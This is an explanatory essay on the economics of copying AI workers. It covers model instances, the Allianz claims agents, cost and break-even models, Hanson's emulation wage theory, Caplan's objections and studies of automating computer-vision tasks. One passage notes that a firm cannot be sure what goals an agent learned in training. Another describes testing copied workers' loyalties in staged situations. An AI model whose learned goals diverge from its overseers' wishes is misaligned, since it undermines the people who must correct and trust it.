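# How the ability to copy AI workers changes which tasks firms hand to machines

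## What it means to copy an AI worker

Copying an AI worker means running the same trained model several times at once, each time on a different piece of work. A firm that wants a second human bookkeeper has to find and hire someone, then wait while they learn the job. A firm that already uses an AI system for its books can start a second copy within moments, and a thousand more if it can pay for the computing capacity, or compute. Some economists and writers on AI expect wages to fall towards the price of machines, while others expect people to move into handling exceptions and checking results. The outcome depends largely on which costs copying removes and which remain.

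### Weights, instances and context

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as the parameters that determine what output a model gives for a given input. Developers train a model by running it on billions or trillions of examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file, which anyone who has it can copy like any other file. Once a developer has published the weights, users can pass them on without asking.

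An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions, working memory and task. An agent is an instance that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. One set of chips with the weights loaded can serve many instances at once, so there can be many more instances than copies of the model's files. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a product announcement from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a typical arrangement in which a lead agent breaks a job into pieces and passes them to other agents, which work in parallel, each with its own instructions and tools.

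Every instance starts with whatever skill training has put into the weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay about future systems that can do nearly anything a person can, imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers, including their judgement and tacit knowledge. The essay puts its chance of being roughly right at 25%. Copying tacit knowledge is doubtful for present systems, because weights hold what was in the training data, and that data did not include an insurer's unwritten custom about late claims or yesterday's telephone call with a policyholder.

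For job knowledge, an instance depends on its context, meaning its instructions, documents and earlier steps. Context is limited in length and by default does not outlast the session. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A firm can supply the missing knowledge by putting its records into the context, having agents keep notes between sessions, or fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning is further training on the firm's own examples, and it changes the model's weights. In 2026 Anthropic added a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful habits, then rewrites the stored notes so that what one agent recorded reaches the rest. Job knowledge then spreads almost as easily as skill does, provided that a person or an agent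 has written it down.

Copies of a model also tend to favour the same answers. Because their weights are identical, they assign the same probabilities to possible answers when given the same input, although each instance usually picks among them with some randomness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, similarly describes a model's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because so many people send it similar messages. If an adjuster misreads a flood exclusion, the error affects their own files, but a model that misreads it is liable to repeat the error in every instance, on every file where the exclusion matters.

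### An insurer after a storm

When a storm cuts the power in Australia, food spoils in many refrigerators at once, and home contents policies typically cover the loss. The claims are simple, but they arrive when the insurer's staff are busy with more serious damage. Such a claim could take four days or more, according to *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, Allianz's account of its own AI system. In July 2025, Allianz put seven AI agents to work on food-spoilage claims under AUD 500, in a project named Nemo that went live in under 100 days.

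A planner agent starts the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that the policy covers spoiled food in severe weather, the weather agent looks for a weather event that matches the claim, the fraud agent looks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent calculates the payment. An audit agent then summarises what the others decided and sends the file to a human claims professional, who decides whether to pay. To process ten thousand claims, the insurer runs the same seven agents ten thousand times, without recruiting anyone for those roles.

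The agents finish their part in less than five minutes. The whole claim now takes a day or a few hours, and Allianz reports an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. Most of the remaining wait therefore comes after the agents finish, presumably while the claim awaits a human decision and then payment. These figures come from Allianz and measure elapsed time, which can fall a lot even if staff spend almost as many hours on claims. In January 2026, Allianz and Anthropic went on to announce custom agents for claims in areas such as motor and health insurance, where the sums are often larger and the facts harder to establish.

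### Four costs, of which copying removes one

To call AI labour nearly free to copy is correct, and it describes one cost out of four.

| Cost | AI system | Human claims adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Making the worker fit for the task | Building, adapting, connecting and testing, once for the task | Recruiting, training and sometimes licensing, once for each person |
| Adding another worker | Almost nothing | All of the row above, again |
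| Running | Compute, for every claim | Wages, for every hour, busy or slack |
| Checking | A reviewer's time, for every claim or for a sample | A supervisor's or examiner's time, usually less as the adjuster gains experience |

The developer pays the hundreds of millions that went into the model and tries to recover the money in the price of each use. The insurer, or a vendor working for it, pays the fixed cost of automation, which covers connecting the system to policy records, writing its instructions, and testing it on old claims. In the economic model in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), this fixed cost depends on the accuracy the firm needs and determines whether adoption pays at all. The cost of each use then determines how the work is divided between AI and people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds that the fixed cost per deployment falls as deployments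 multiply, so the system gets cheaper even if it gets no better. The first paper counts maintenance as a fixed cost, and the second counts it as recurring. Recurring seems more accurate for an insurer whose policy wording changes every year.

An employer of human workers pays the equivalent of the fixed cost repeatedly. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' guide to the occupation, *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators*, describes beginners working on small claims under an experienced colleague and moving to larger ones as they learn; some states also require a course or an examination. The occupation had 389,700 jobs in 2025. The bureau projects a 6% decline by 2035 but expects about 21,600 openings a year, roughly one for every eighteen jobs, all to replace people who leave.

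Discussions of copying AI workers most often leave out the cost of checking their output. Suppose the storm brings 10,000 claims and a reviewer needs two minutes for each summary. At the American median of $37.51 an hour, checking them all takes about 333 hours and costs about $12,500, however little the compute costs. Checking one in ten takes 33 hours, but the rest go out unreviewed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of how firms group tasks into jobs, suggests that for many steps checking the output takes less time than doing the work, which is why having a machine do the work and a person check it can save money. But as long as a person checks every file, the cost of checking limits the saving.

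Errors that get past the checker cost money too. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that for high-value actions, such as signing contracts or settling trades, the expected liability is orders of magnitude larger than the cost of compute, and that cheaper chips do not reduce it. Capping the size of a claim limits the loss from each error. If one food-spoilage payment in a hundred is wrong by AUD 250, errors add an average of AUD 2.50 to the cost of each claim, which may be partly why Allianz began with food-spoilage claims.

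For *N* claims the total comes to

*C* = *F* + *N*(*r* + *sv* + *e*),

where *F* is the fixed cost of automation, *r* the running cost of one claim, *s* the share of claims that someone checks, *v* the cost of one check and *e* the expected loss per claim from errors that slip through, which rises as *s* falls. The cost of copying is too small to need a term. Setting *C* against the cost of having people do the same claims gives a break-even volume.

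### Jobs, labour supply and supervisors

Firms hire people for whole jobs but automate individual tasks. *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, an entry in the American occupational database O*NET OnLine, divides the job into 29 tasks, from examining claim forms to attending trials. Some of these are oversight: supervising adjusters, re-examining claims they have investigated, and paying claims up to a set level of authority. Nemo's agents do a handful of the 29 tasks, and only for small claims of one type.

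Whether a firm can separate a task from a job depends on how closely the task is tied to the job's other tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises work by the economists Garicano, Li and Wu on this point. In a weak bundle, AI can take over one task and leave the human with the rest. In a strong bundle, the tasks support each other and the job can stay whole. For example, an insurance firm can easily separate confirming that a storm hit Adelaide on a certain night from the rest of an adjuster's job. Separating the interview with a claimant from the judgement of whether the claim is honest is harder, because the adjuster uses what they noticed in the interview to make that judgement.

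The firm also chooses how to group tasks into jobs. In a sequence of *n* tasks, it can separate or keep together each of the *n* − 1 pairs of adjacent tasks, so *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* counts 2^(*n*−1) possible sets of jobs, or four for three tasks and 64 for seven. Broader jobs need workers with more skills, who cost more, while narrower jobs need more hand-offs. When AI performs a chain of steps and a person verifies only the final result, that person needs less skill and less time. Whether jobs then grow broader or narrower depends on how much coordination is still needed.

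Copying most directly affects the supply of labour. Economists call supply elastic when a small rise in pay produces much more of it, and fixed when no rise produces any more. In the week after a storm, the supply of trained insurance adjusters is close to fixed. The insurer can pay overtime or move staff from other roles (the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that claims examiners may help adjusters after a natural disaster), but it cannot train new adjusters in time. Over several years, higher pay would attract recruits. The supply of AI instances is elastic within an hour, as long as there is compute to rent, and *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that a single successful agent can work in many jobs at once, which no human can. Extra demand raises pay when the supply of labour is fixed, but mostly raises the quantity supplied when it is elastic. For the economy as a whole,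 however, the supply of instances can grow only as fast as the supply of chips and power.

One old explanation for why firms have supervisors is that when several people produce something together, an outsider cannot easily tell who contributed what, so each has some temptation to slack and somebody has to watch. Supervisors also coordinate the work, catch mistakes, take the cases their juniors cannot handle and answer for the result. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that developers can in principle design agents with no inclination to shirk, which would remove the need to monitor effort. They are far less sure about the rest of supervision, because a firm cannot be certain what goals an agent has learned in training.

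Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Zhong in which a decision passes along a chain, and each member may correct an error or introduce a new one. The best order depends on each member's chance of correcting an error divided by their chance of adding one, and the member with the highest ratio decides last. At present that member is likely to be a person, as at Allianz, but the model doesn't require it.

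### Five views and three questions of fact

Five views of the consequences start from these facts. The first is that copying makes labour as plentiful as hardware, so pay for any work the copies can do falls towards the cost of compute. This view draws heavily on writing about emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. The second is that firms will automate the tasks they repeat most often, because the fixed cost is then spread over the most uses. In the third, which comes from a theory of hierarchies, copies handle routine cases and people handle exceptions. The number of people needed depends on the span of control, or how many workers one helper can serve. In the fourth, economists of the firm ask whether cheaper coordination lets companies grow, and whether it makes the people who coordinate more or less valuable. The fifth is that once doing the work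 is cheap, the scarce input becomes verification, or checking that the work is correct and does what was wanted.

They differ partly on questions of fact: how much parallel copies cost to run, how well they divide a job, which tasks firms have actually handed over, including checking and approving, and whether copies make the same mistakes, so that one fails to catch what another missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a test of more than 350 models, found that on one leaderboard two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, though these were different models rather than copies of one.

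## The view that copying makes labour as plentiful as hardware

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen to wages if workers were software. He imagined emulations, which he first called uploads and later ems. To make one, engineers would scan a brain, record its cells and connections, and run a model of them on a computer. Hanson chose emulations because designing intelligence from scratch might prove harder than porting it from a brain, but his argument about wages applies to any worker that can do a person's whole job and can be copied.

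### One contract lawyer, copied

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who is already an emulation and is indifferent to there being more lawyers like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have her training but not her job, possessions or spouse. She agrees if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. When lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every copy adds to the competition for contract work, so pay falls until it is close to the lowest that any capable emulation will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them copies of her, and many of the earlier lawyers have lost their jobs.

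This requires four conditions. The copy must do all of a lawyer's work, since one that only drafted clauses would leave the negotiating to someone else. Lenders must be able to get their money back, which Hanson thinks they could do by refusing credit to every copy of anyone who defaults on purpose. Governments must allow copying or fail to prevent it. And the emulations must be too numerous to keep wages up by agreement. If one family of copies did all the work in a trade, it could limit its numbers and charge well above the cost of making another copy, as software companies do.

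Few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for bare upkeep, which is less than the lawyer's minimum. But those who are willing get copied more, and lenders would seek them out as the most likely to repay. Because a copy inherits its original's attitudes exactly, the willing soon make up most of the workforce, and wages fall towards upkeep. Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that once emulations of a thousand people compete for jobs, with a thousand useful tweaks to their minds available, almost all wages settle within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.

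The argument also depends on factories producing hardware as fast as employers want workers. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that as long as renting a computer costs less than a skilled emulation earns, it is profitable to make another copy. The extra copies raise the rent on computers and lower the wage until the two are equal. If chip factories expand slowly, the rent and the wage settle at a higher level, and chip owners collect much of the gain.

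### Wages that rise first and fall later

Machines have mostly raised the demand for skilled labour since economists began worrying about them in the 1820s, so a theory in which they lower wages has to explain what changes. Hanson offered an explanation in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), which distinguishes machines that complement workers from machines that replace them. A machine complements workers when doing its own job better makes their jobs more valuable. For example, a fast weather database makes a claims adjuster more productive, while a machine that does the adjuster's job replaces the adjuster. Both effects can operate at once, because a machine that takes one person's job still complements everyone in the other jobs.

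In the simplest version of the model, output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^α × *K*^β × *M*^γ,

where *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is every other kind of capital, from factories to education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input grows by 1%. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines able to do anything a worker can, or *L* = *H* + *U*.

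Investors can use hardware either as ordinary computers or as machine workers. They build no machine workers as long as the hardware would earn more as ordinary computers. During this period, cheaper computers raise output per person, and wages rise with it. Once a machine worker earns as much as an ordinary computer, investors build both, and the cost of hardware then determines everyone's wage.

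Hanson uses deliberately cautious settings of 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β and 0.02 for γ. He assumes that the population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. Before machine workers pay for themselves, output grows by 4.3% a year and wages by about 2.8%. Afterwards, output grows by 45% a year and wages halve every two years. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 at the start, and a machine that could replace them would cost $1.7 million a year.

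| Year | Yearly cost of a machine worker | Human wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,700,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | $212,000 | $47,000 |
| 10 | $53,000 | $53,000 |
| 12 | $27,000 | $27,000 |
| 14 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| 20 | $1,700 | $1,700 |

The worker's pay rises for ten years with no sign of trouble, then falls back to where it started in about ten months. People who own a steady share of the economy's capital still get richer, because total output is growing so fast. People who live on wages alone can end up earning less than they need to survive.

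The turn is abrupt because machines in this version become able to do every job on the same day. Hanson's second version ranks jobs by how far people outperform machines. Machines do the jobs where people's advantage is smallest, people do the rest, and the border between them moves up as computers get cheaper. The human wage equals the cost of a machine multiplied by people's advantage in the job at the border. If a person does that job three times as well as a machine, they earn three times what the machine costs.

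In Hanson's example, people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the line as in the job one quarter along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three quarters in four years. Over those years, the cost of a machine falls to a quarter of its starting level while people's advantage at the border triples, so the wage falls by a quarter even though output per person more than doubles.

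Whether wages keep falling depends on how much better people are than machines at the hardest jobs. If that advantage has a limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. If it keeps growing quickly enough as jobs get harder, wages can rise for ever. Hanson also allows for owners of capital who will pay extra to have a person serve them. If such human-only work keeps a fixed share of output, wages rise with the economy again. With a labour exponent of 0.05, the economy then doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months without such work. The model cannot show which case is real, because Hanson assumes the size of people's advantage in the hardest jobs.

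### What employers would do with copies

Copying changes training first. If training an adjuster costs $60,000, an insurer that needs a thousand human adjusters pays $60 million. With emulations, it could train twenty candidates for $1.2 million and make a thousand copies of the best one, at $1,200 a worker. In Hanson's account, employers therefore want varied trainees to choose from and nearly identical workers. The practice favours skills that take a long time to learn and that many employers want in the same form. Hanson thinks contract law is such a trade, partly because many standardised workers can build a shared reputation. He says the practice is slowed by differences between jobs and by people learning most jobs mainly through watching and working with colleagues.

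Employers would also be choosy about whom to copy. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", a clan being all the copies of one person, and compares their members with Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. This favours work in which the best person is far better than a good one. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *The Duplicator*, about a machine that makes instant copies of people, also starts from the scarcity of exceptional people's time. A chief executive or a leading biologist has far more demands on their time than they can meet, and many other people work around their schedule. Copies of the chief executive could make decisions at every level of the company, and copies of the biologist could follow up every idea she had to drop. The people who manage such schedules would presumably have less to do. In creative trades, however, a large clan could be at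 a disadvantage because its members think too much alike.

Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams for work that depends on people who already know how to work together. Where demand is large, a team would start together, socialise mostly among themselves, almost never break up, and end or retire together. In smaller, specialised markets, colleagues would come and go separately. Copying a team saves the months new colleagues spend learning each other's habits, so it suits jobs with many hand-offs that recur in much the same form. Hanson expects team members to be alike in age and similar respects but to differ in their information and ways of thinking, so a good team would consist of copies of different people.

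In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs do most of the work. An emulation makes a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur stops or retires by the end of it. Many of its tasks take about an hour of its own experience. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but what a spur learns is lost to later work. Using spurs would not be worthwhile if remembering each task would make a worker more than three times as productive. Spurs therefore suit short, self-contained tasks that teach the worker little. They also suit confidential tasks. A police spur could read someone's private files, report only violations of the law, and then end, so that no memory of the other contents remained. The same method would work for auditing and counselling.

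Shulman goes further than Hanson in describing what employers could gain if copies don't mind being deleted. A person's output varies widely with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour. For longer work, the employer would have one copy read the background material, save that copy, and start the subtasks from the saved state. Employers could also train thousands of copies by different methods, test them, and build the next generation from those that did best. This works where a test reflects what the job requires, so it should favour work with measurable results.

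Copies that would sacrifice themselves for the aims of their group form what Shulman calls a superorganism. Its members also have an advantage in jobs that depend on trust. Shulman's examples are police, bureaucrats and teams of treaty inspectors. An employer can test a saved copy's loyalties at length, in staged situations if necessary, then run any number of copies from that state and replace them before their values drift. If every improved emulation copied itself freely, wages would fall to subsistence and whoever had paid for the improvement would earn little from it. A superorganism could limit its own numbers and so keep the price of its labour up without patent law. One of Hanson's conditions would then fail and pay would stay above the cost of hardware, though the group as a whole might keep the difference.

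### More output, and a ceiling on pay

Karnofsky argues that copying workers would also speed up growth by increasing the number of people having ideas. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, and cheap copying would restore it. In his example, 100 people make 100 units of output, every ten units pay for one more copy, and ideas raise productivity by 5% in a year. The next year 110 people make 115.5 units, and growth speeds up from there. Karnofsky notes that ideas may get harder to find and that economists disagree about how well this pattern fits the past. He leaves open whether the outcome would be an end to scarcity or a race among people to make the most copies of themselves. Faster growth does not protect wages if the supply of workers grows even faster, as Hanson's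 figures show.

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a ceiling on wages that needs no emulations and no copied workers as such. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means knowing how to turn compute into every kind of useful work, and he assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit. For each kind of work, the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q*/α,

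where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute that firms devote to the work, and α is now the compute it takes to replicate one unit of human labour. Restrepo proves that machines eventually do all the work on which continued growth depends, such as producing energy or advancing science, although people may go on doing some of it alongside them. After that, a person's labour is worth the compute it saves. The wage is the price of a unit of compute multiplied by the number of units needed to replicate the most demanding task the person can do.

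Suppose compute costs $2 a unit and a worker can do three tasks, which would take a machine one, three and eight units an hour. The worker does the third and earns $16 an hour. No firm will pay more, because the compute to do the same work costs $16. If a better algorithm did the third task with four units, the most a firm would pay for it would drop to $8. Some work that isn't essential to growth, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the compute needed to automate it would cost. Firms leave it to people because so many are available that automating it would waste compute.

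Restrepo is more optimistic than Hanson about total wages. He shows that they can't end up below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, though individual workers can still lose. The guarantee no longer holds if people and machines need other scarce resources, since workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land or energy. Hanson's model includes factories and other capital that every worker needs, and it assumes that doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. These differences probably explain much of their disagreement. Both find that labour's share of income shrinks towards zero (in Hanson's case, unless people keep some work to themselves). Restrepo's title refers to the result that the economy would barely change if half of all people stopped working.

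Restrepo argues that the order in which firms automate tasks depends on what is scarce. If compute is scarce, firms start with the tasks in each occupation that need the least compute, and wages change without sudden jumps. If algorithms are the obstacle, firms automate tasks in whatever order researchers solve them. A worker's pay can then fall suddenly when the last of their tasks becomes feasible to automate, because they have no other tasks to move to. Restrepo puts the economy's peak computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. On those figures, all the world's chips could have run between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The stock of chips has grown since, and an AI model does not have to match a brain operation for operation, but on numbers like these the supply of hardware would have limited how many copies could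 run.

### Caplan's objections

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, agrees in *What the Future Holds*, a post in his newsletter Bet On It, that wages for people and machines will fall to subsistence because the machines will be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes. He also agrees that people will live well on their other assets. He disagrees with *The Age of Em* about what kind of worker employers would copy, how they would motivate it and how fast the copies could multiply.

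In a review for Econlib, Caplan asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that the most productive people he knew were nothing like that, and asked Caplan to name some who were. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, also on the blog, he added that docility is a poor fit for jobs that call for creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion. Each may be right about different work. An insurer loses nothing if the worker that settles claims for spoiled food is docile, but it could lose a good deal if the one that negotiates with a contractor is.

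The argument about motivation depends on how much employers know about what each worker can do, which copying would change. In a second round on Econlib (2016), Caplan pointed out that an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the ninetieth percentile has to kill nine in ten. Harsh quotas backfire because the owner doesn't know what each worker can manage. Caplan expected owners of emulations to know much more, since most emulations would descend from a few exceptional people.

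Caplan also referred Hanson to the literature on slavery, which Hanson summarised in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*. Owners relied on pain for rowing, mining and picking cotton, but in complex jobs they more often gave slaves some discretion and a share of the earnings, because harshness interfered with attention and judgement. Hanson also argued that if one productive worker accepts a set of terms, or has them imposed, copies of that worker can fill a whole sector. The number of people willing to work on those terms therefore hardly matters, and the terms that get the most work done will prevail.

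Caplan (2016) replied that cheap copying would let employers see exactly what a worker can do. An employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and hold every other copy to the standard they reach. Peter McCluskey, a reader of the post, identified what looks like the weakest point in this argument, which is that the trial reveals what other copies can do only if the tasks are fairly uniform and stay that way for a long time. The trial would be a poor guide for a manager whose work changes every month, though it would be a good one for ten thousand similar claims.

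Caplan also objects to how fast Hanson expects an economy of emulations to grow, doubling every month or so. Caplan sees hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and says that people would have to do any crucial task the emulations did badly, at human speed. He would be amazed if growth even doubled. Hanson replied that anyone could have said the same before farming or before industry, and that such obstacles had delayed those changes without stopping them. Caplan's argument is stronger on timing, since doubling every month means clearing one bottleneck after another at an increasing rate. But Hanson's argument that copying lowers wages can hold even if growth is slow. Scarce hardware delays the fall in pay and raises the level at which it stops. Work that only people can do is a more serious obstacle to the argument, since wages keep rising in Hanson's simplest model if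 such work holds a fixed share of output.

### From emulations to today's models

In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) extended his argument to intelligent programs in general, and much of it applies to AI instances. A developer trains a model once and runs it many times, tests one version before releasing it, and starts each session from the same saved weights, so by default an instance is a spur, a copy made for a short task and then ended. Trying a model on old files before trusting it with new ones is the everyday equivalent of Caplan's trial with a few dozen copies, and McCluskey's caveat applies to it too.

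The human motives in Hanson's argument do not apply to AI models. An emulated lawyer would rather not copy herself below a certain wage, and she gets tired, wants company and may resent being deleted. Much of Hanson's argument deals with how competition lowers the wage she will accept. The AI models that firms now buy receive no wage, and the customer pays for the compute plus whatever margin the developer can add. The price can therefore fall to the running cost without loans, consent or generations of selection, provided that several developers offer models good enough for the task. A developer with no rival, like Shulman's restrained superorganism, can charge more. Firms also do not need threats or bonuses to make an instance work. A thousand instances of one model also lack some of the differences that emulations of a thousand different people would have.

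Emulations and AI instances differ most in how they learn on the job. A reader of Caplan's review suggested switching on an emulated chef for one recipe and then switching it off. Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. An emulation would learn these things as a person does, and its employer could then copy the experienced worker. An AI instance keeps such knowledge only if somebody writes it into notes or trains it into the weights. Until that works as well as human memory, the wage argument is strongest for tasks that a newcomer with good instructions could do on the first day.

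An emulation can also, by definition, do its original's whole job, whereas a present model can do only some of the tasks in it. The cost of compute limits what a firm will pay for those tasks, and cheap machine work on them can make the remaining tasks more valuable. If a machine does an adjuster's weather checks for a few cents, the adjuster may earn more for interviewing claimants, because each interview settles a claim sooner. In Hanson's terms, the machines still complement the part of the job they can't do, so pay for the whole job need not be near the cost of compute.

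If an insurer moved an emulated adjuster from spoiled-food claims to flood claims, the adjuster would learn the new work by asking colleagues and making some mistakes. But the insurer has to pay much of the fixed cost of automation again before an AI system can make the same switch.

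## The view that volume decides which tasks are automated

An insurer pays once to adapt an AI system to flood claims, whether it receives forty claims or forty thousand. Ordinary software works the same way. A payroll program is expensive to write but cheap to run for each additional employee, so only a large employer can justify writing one. Economists who apply this reasoning to AI expect firms to automate the tasks they repeat most. An easy task that comes up twice a month may therefore stay with a person longer than a harder one that comes up every minute.

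### The break-even volume

Let *F*, *r* and *e* again stand for the fixed cost, the running cost per case and the expected loss per case from errors, and let *v* now be the checking cost averaged over all *N* cases that the system handles before it needs replacing. If a case costs *h* when people do it, the machine is cheaper when

*F*/*N* + *r* + *v* + *e* < *h*.

Provided that *h* is larger than *r* + *v* + *e*, the break-even volume is

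*N* = *F* / (*h* − *r* − *v* − *e*).

Suppose the fixed cost *F* is $300,000, *r* + *v* + *e* comes to $4 a case, and the human cost is $10 a case. Each case the machine handles saves $6, so it takes 50,000 cases to recover the fixed cost. A firm with 20,000 cases would pay $15 a case for set-up and $4 for everything else, a total of $19, so it keeps its staff. A vendor that serves ten such firms has 200,000 cases, which lowers the set-up cost to $1.50 a case and the total to $5.50. It can charge $8 a case and leave both itself and the firms better off.

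Difficulty still matters, because a harder task usually costs more to set up, takes longer to check and produces more errors. If *r* + *v* + *e* rose to $9, the break-even volume would be 300,000 cases. If it rose above $10, no volume would be enough. This happens when checking the work takes as long as doing it. *N* can also be smaller than it looks, because a change in the task can make part of the set-up useless. An insurer that rewrites its policies every January has to recover the cost of that part from one year's claims.

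### Computer vision in 2024

Most early studies of AI and jobs counted the tasks that AI could technically do. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked which of those tasks a firm would save money by automating. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were better understood than those of language models. One of their examples is a bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than a system would cost.

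The researchers identified 414 visual tasks in American businesses and asked people familiar with the jobs how accurate a worker has to be. They then compared five years of wages with five years of system costs. Visual tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay, and firms acting alone could profitably automate tasks that made up 23% of that pay. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

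The study took its engineering costs from a single forecasting project, which had cost $1.765 million to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain, and applied them to every task. The result does not depend heavily on these figures, although one project looks like a weak basis for them. Cutting engineering costs to a fifth raised the share of tasks worth automating to no more than 33%. Assuming free data, free computing and a small engineering team raised it to 49%.

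The rest was not worth automating because so much visual work consists of small parts of jobs in small firms. Some tasks would not justify spending $1,000 on a system, while others would justify $100 million. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, some of the same researchers conclude that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly.

### How much of a task to hand over

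The break-even formula treats automation as all or nothing. So does the basic model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, where a firm gives the whole task to whichever worker is cheaper after allowing for risk, unless a rule requires a minimum human share. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, published in March 2026 by a team that overlaps with the 2024 one, lets the firm choose how accurate a system to buy. Because extra data and computing improve accuracy less and less, near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than good accuracy. A firm may therefore do best to buy a good system and have people finish the work.

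To estimate how much human time a system saves, the paper uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that corresponds roughly to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach an answer. The share of time saved on the visual part of a task is

(*H*_task − *H*_AI) / (*H*_task − *H*_req),

where *H*_task is the uncertainty at the start, *H*_AI is what remains after the system has done its part, and *H*_req is what remains after a competent person has done the job, since people make mistakes too. When the system matches the person, the share reaches 1 and automation is full. Suppose a zoologist must identify an animal from 256 equally likely species and has to be certain. That takes eight yes-or-no questions. A system that narrows the list to four species leaves two questions and so saves three quarters of the time. The assumption that time is proportional to uncertainty comes largely from laboratory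 studies of reaction and reading times. It probably flatters the machine when the last four species are the ones that are hard to tell apart.

The researchers estimated the cost of accuracy by fine-tuning an image model in 80 configurations. They estimate from the results that a small system saves 80% of human time on a task with two possible answers. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large raises that to 91%. With 500 possible answers, the same increase raises the saving from 35% to 75%.

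They combined these results with wages, firm sizes and a survey of 3,778 people to cover 420 visual tasks. The engineering costs came from the same forecasting project as in 2024, adjusted to $2.14 million for building and $295,000 a year for maintenance.

| Users sharing one system | Share of pay for automatable visual work worth saving |
|---|---|
| One firm | 10.8% |
| All firms in a narrow industry group | 96.7% |
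| The whole US economy | 99.6% |

The firm-level figure is lower than the 2024 figure of 23%, although computing got cheaper in the meantime. The newer model includes only the visual part of each task, with a separate system for each visual decision within it. These two features presumably explain much of the difference. Under the model's assumptions, more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing on their own. Even with systems shared across the economy, the work in question makes up less than 4% of all American pay, because most work is not visual.

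The paper argues that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run. Its firm-level figures support this, with partial automation accounting for 8.4 of the 10.8 percentage points. But when one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points, because a vendor with millions of cases can afford the last few points of accuracy that a single firm can't. How long people keep a share of these tasks therefore depends a good deal on whether firms can use the same system.

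### Sharing one system among many firms

Sharing a system can save money because firms often do the same task in nearly the same way. Each firm that builds its own system pays the fixed cost again, while a vendor serving many firms pays it once. The vendor's computing costs still grow with use, but it can compare its total costs with the combined wages of everyone who does the task at its customers. The 2024 study made the same comparison for the whole economy and found that 88% of visual work would be worth automating if all firms shared one system per task.

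Such figures show what sharing could achieve if it were free to arrange. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that sharing would happen quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to release the data a vendor needs, and selling to many separate companies is slow and expensive. They expected cheaper systems to spread computer vision more than shared ones would.

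The cost of adapting a shared system to each customer can also cancel the gain. In the example above, the ten firms together save $1.2 million before any fixed costs. After the vendor recovers its $300,000, $900,000 remains, or $90,000 per firm. If connecting the system to each firm's records and teaching it that firm's rules costs more than $90,000 per firm, the firms are better off keeping their staff.

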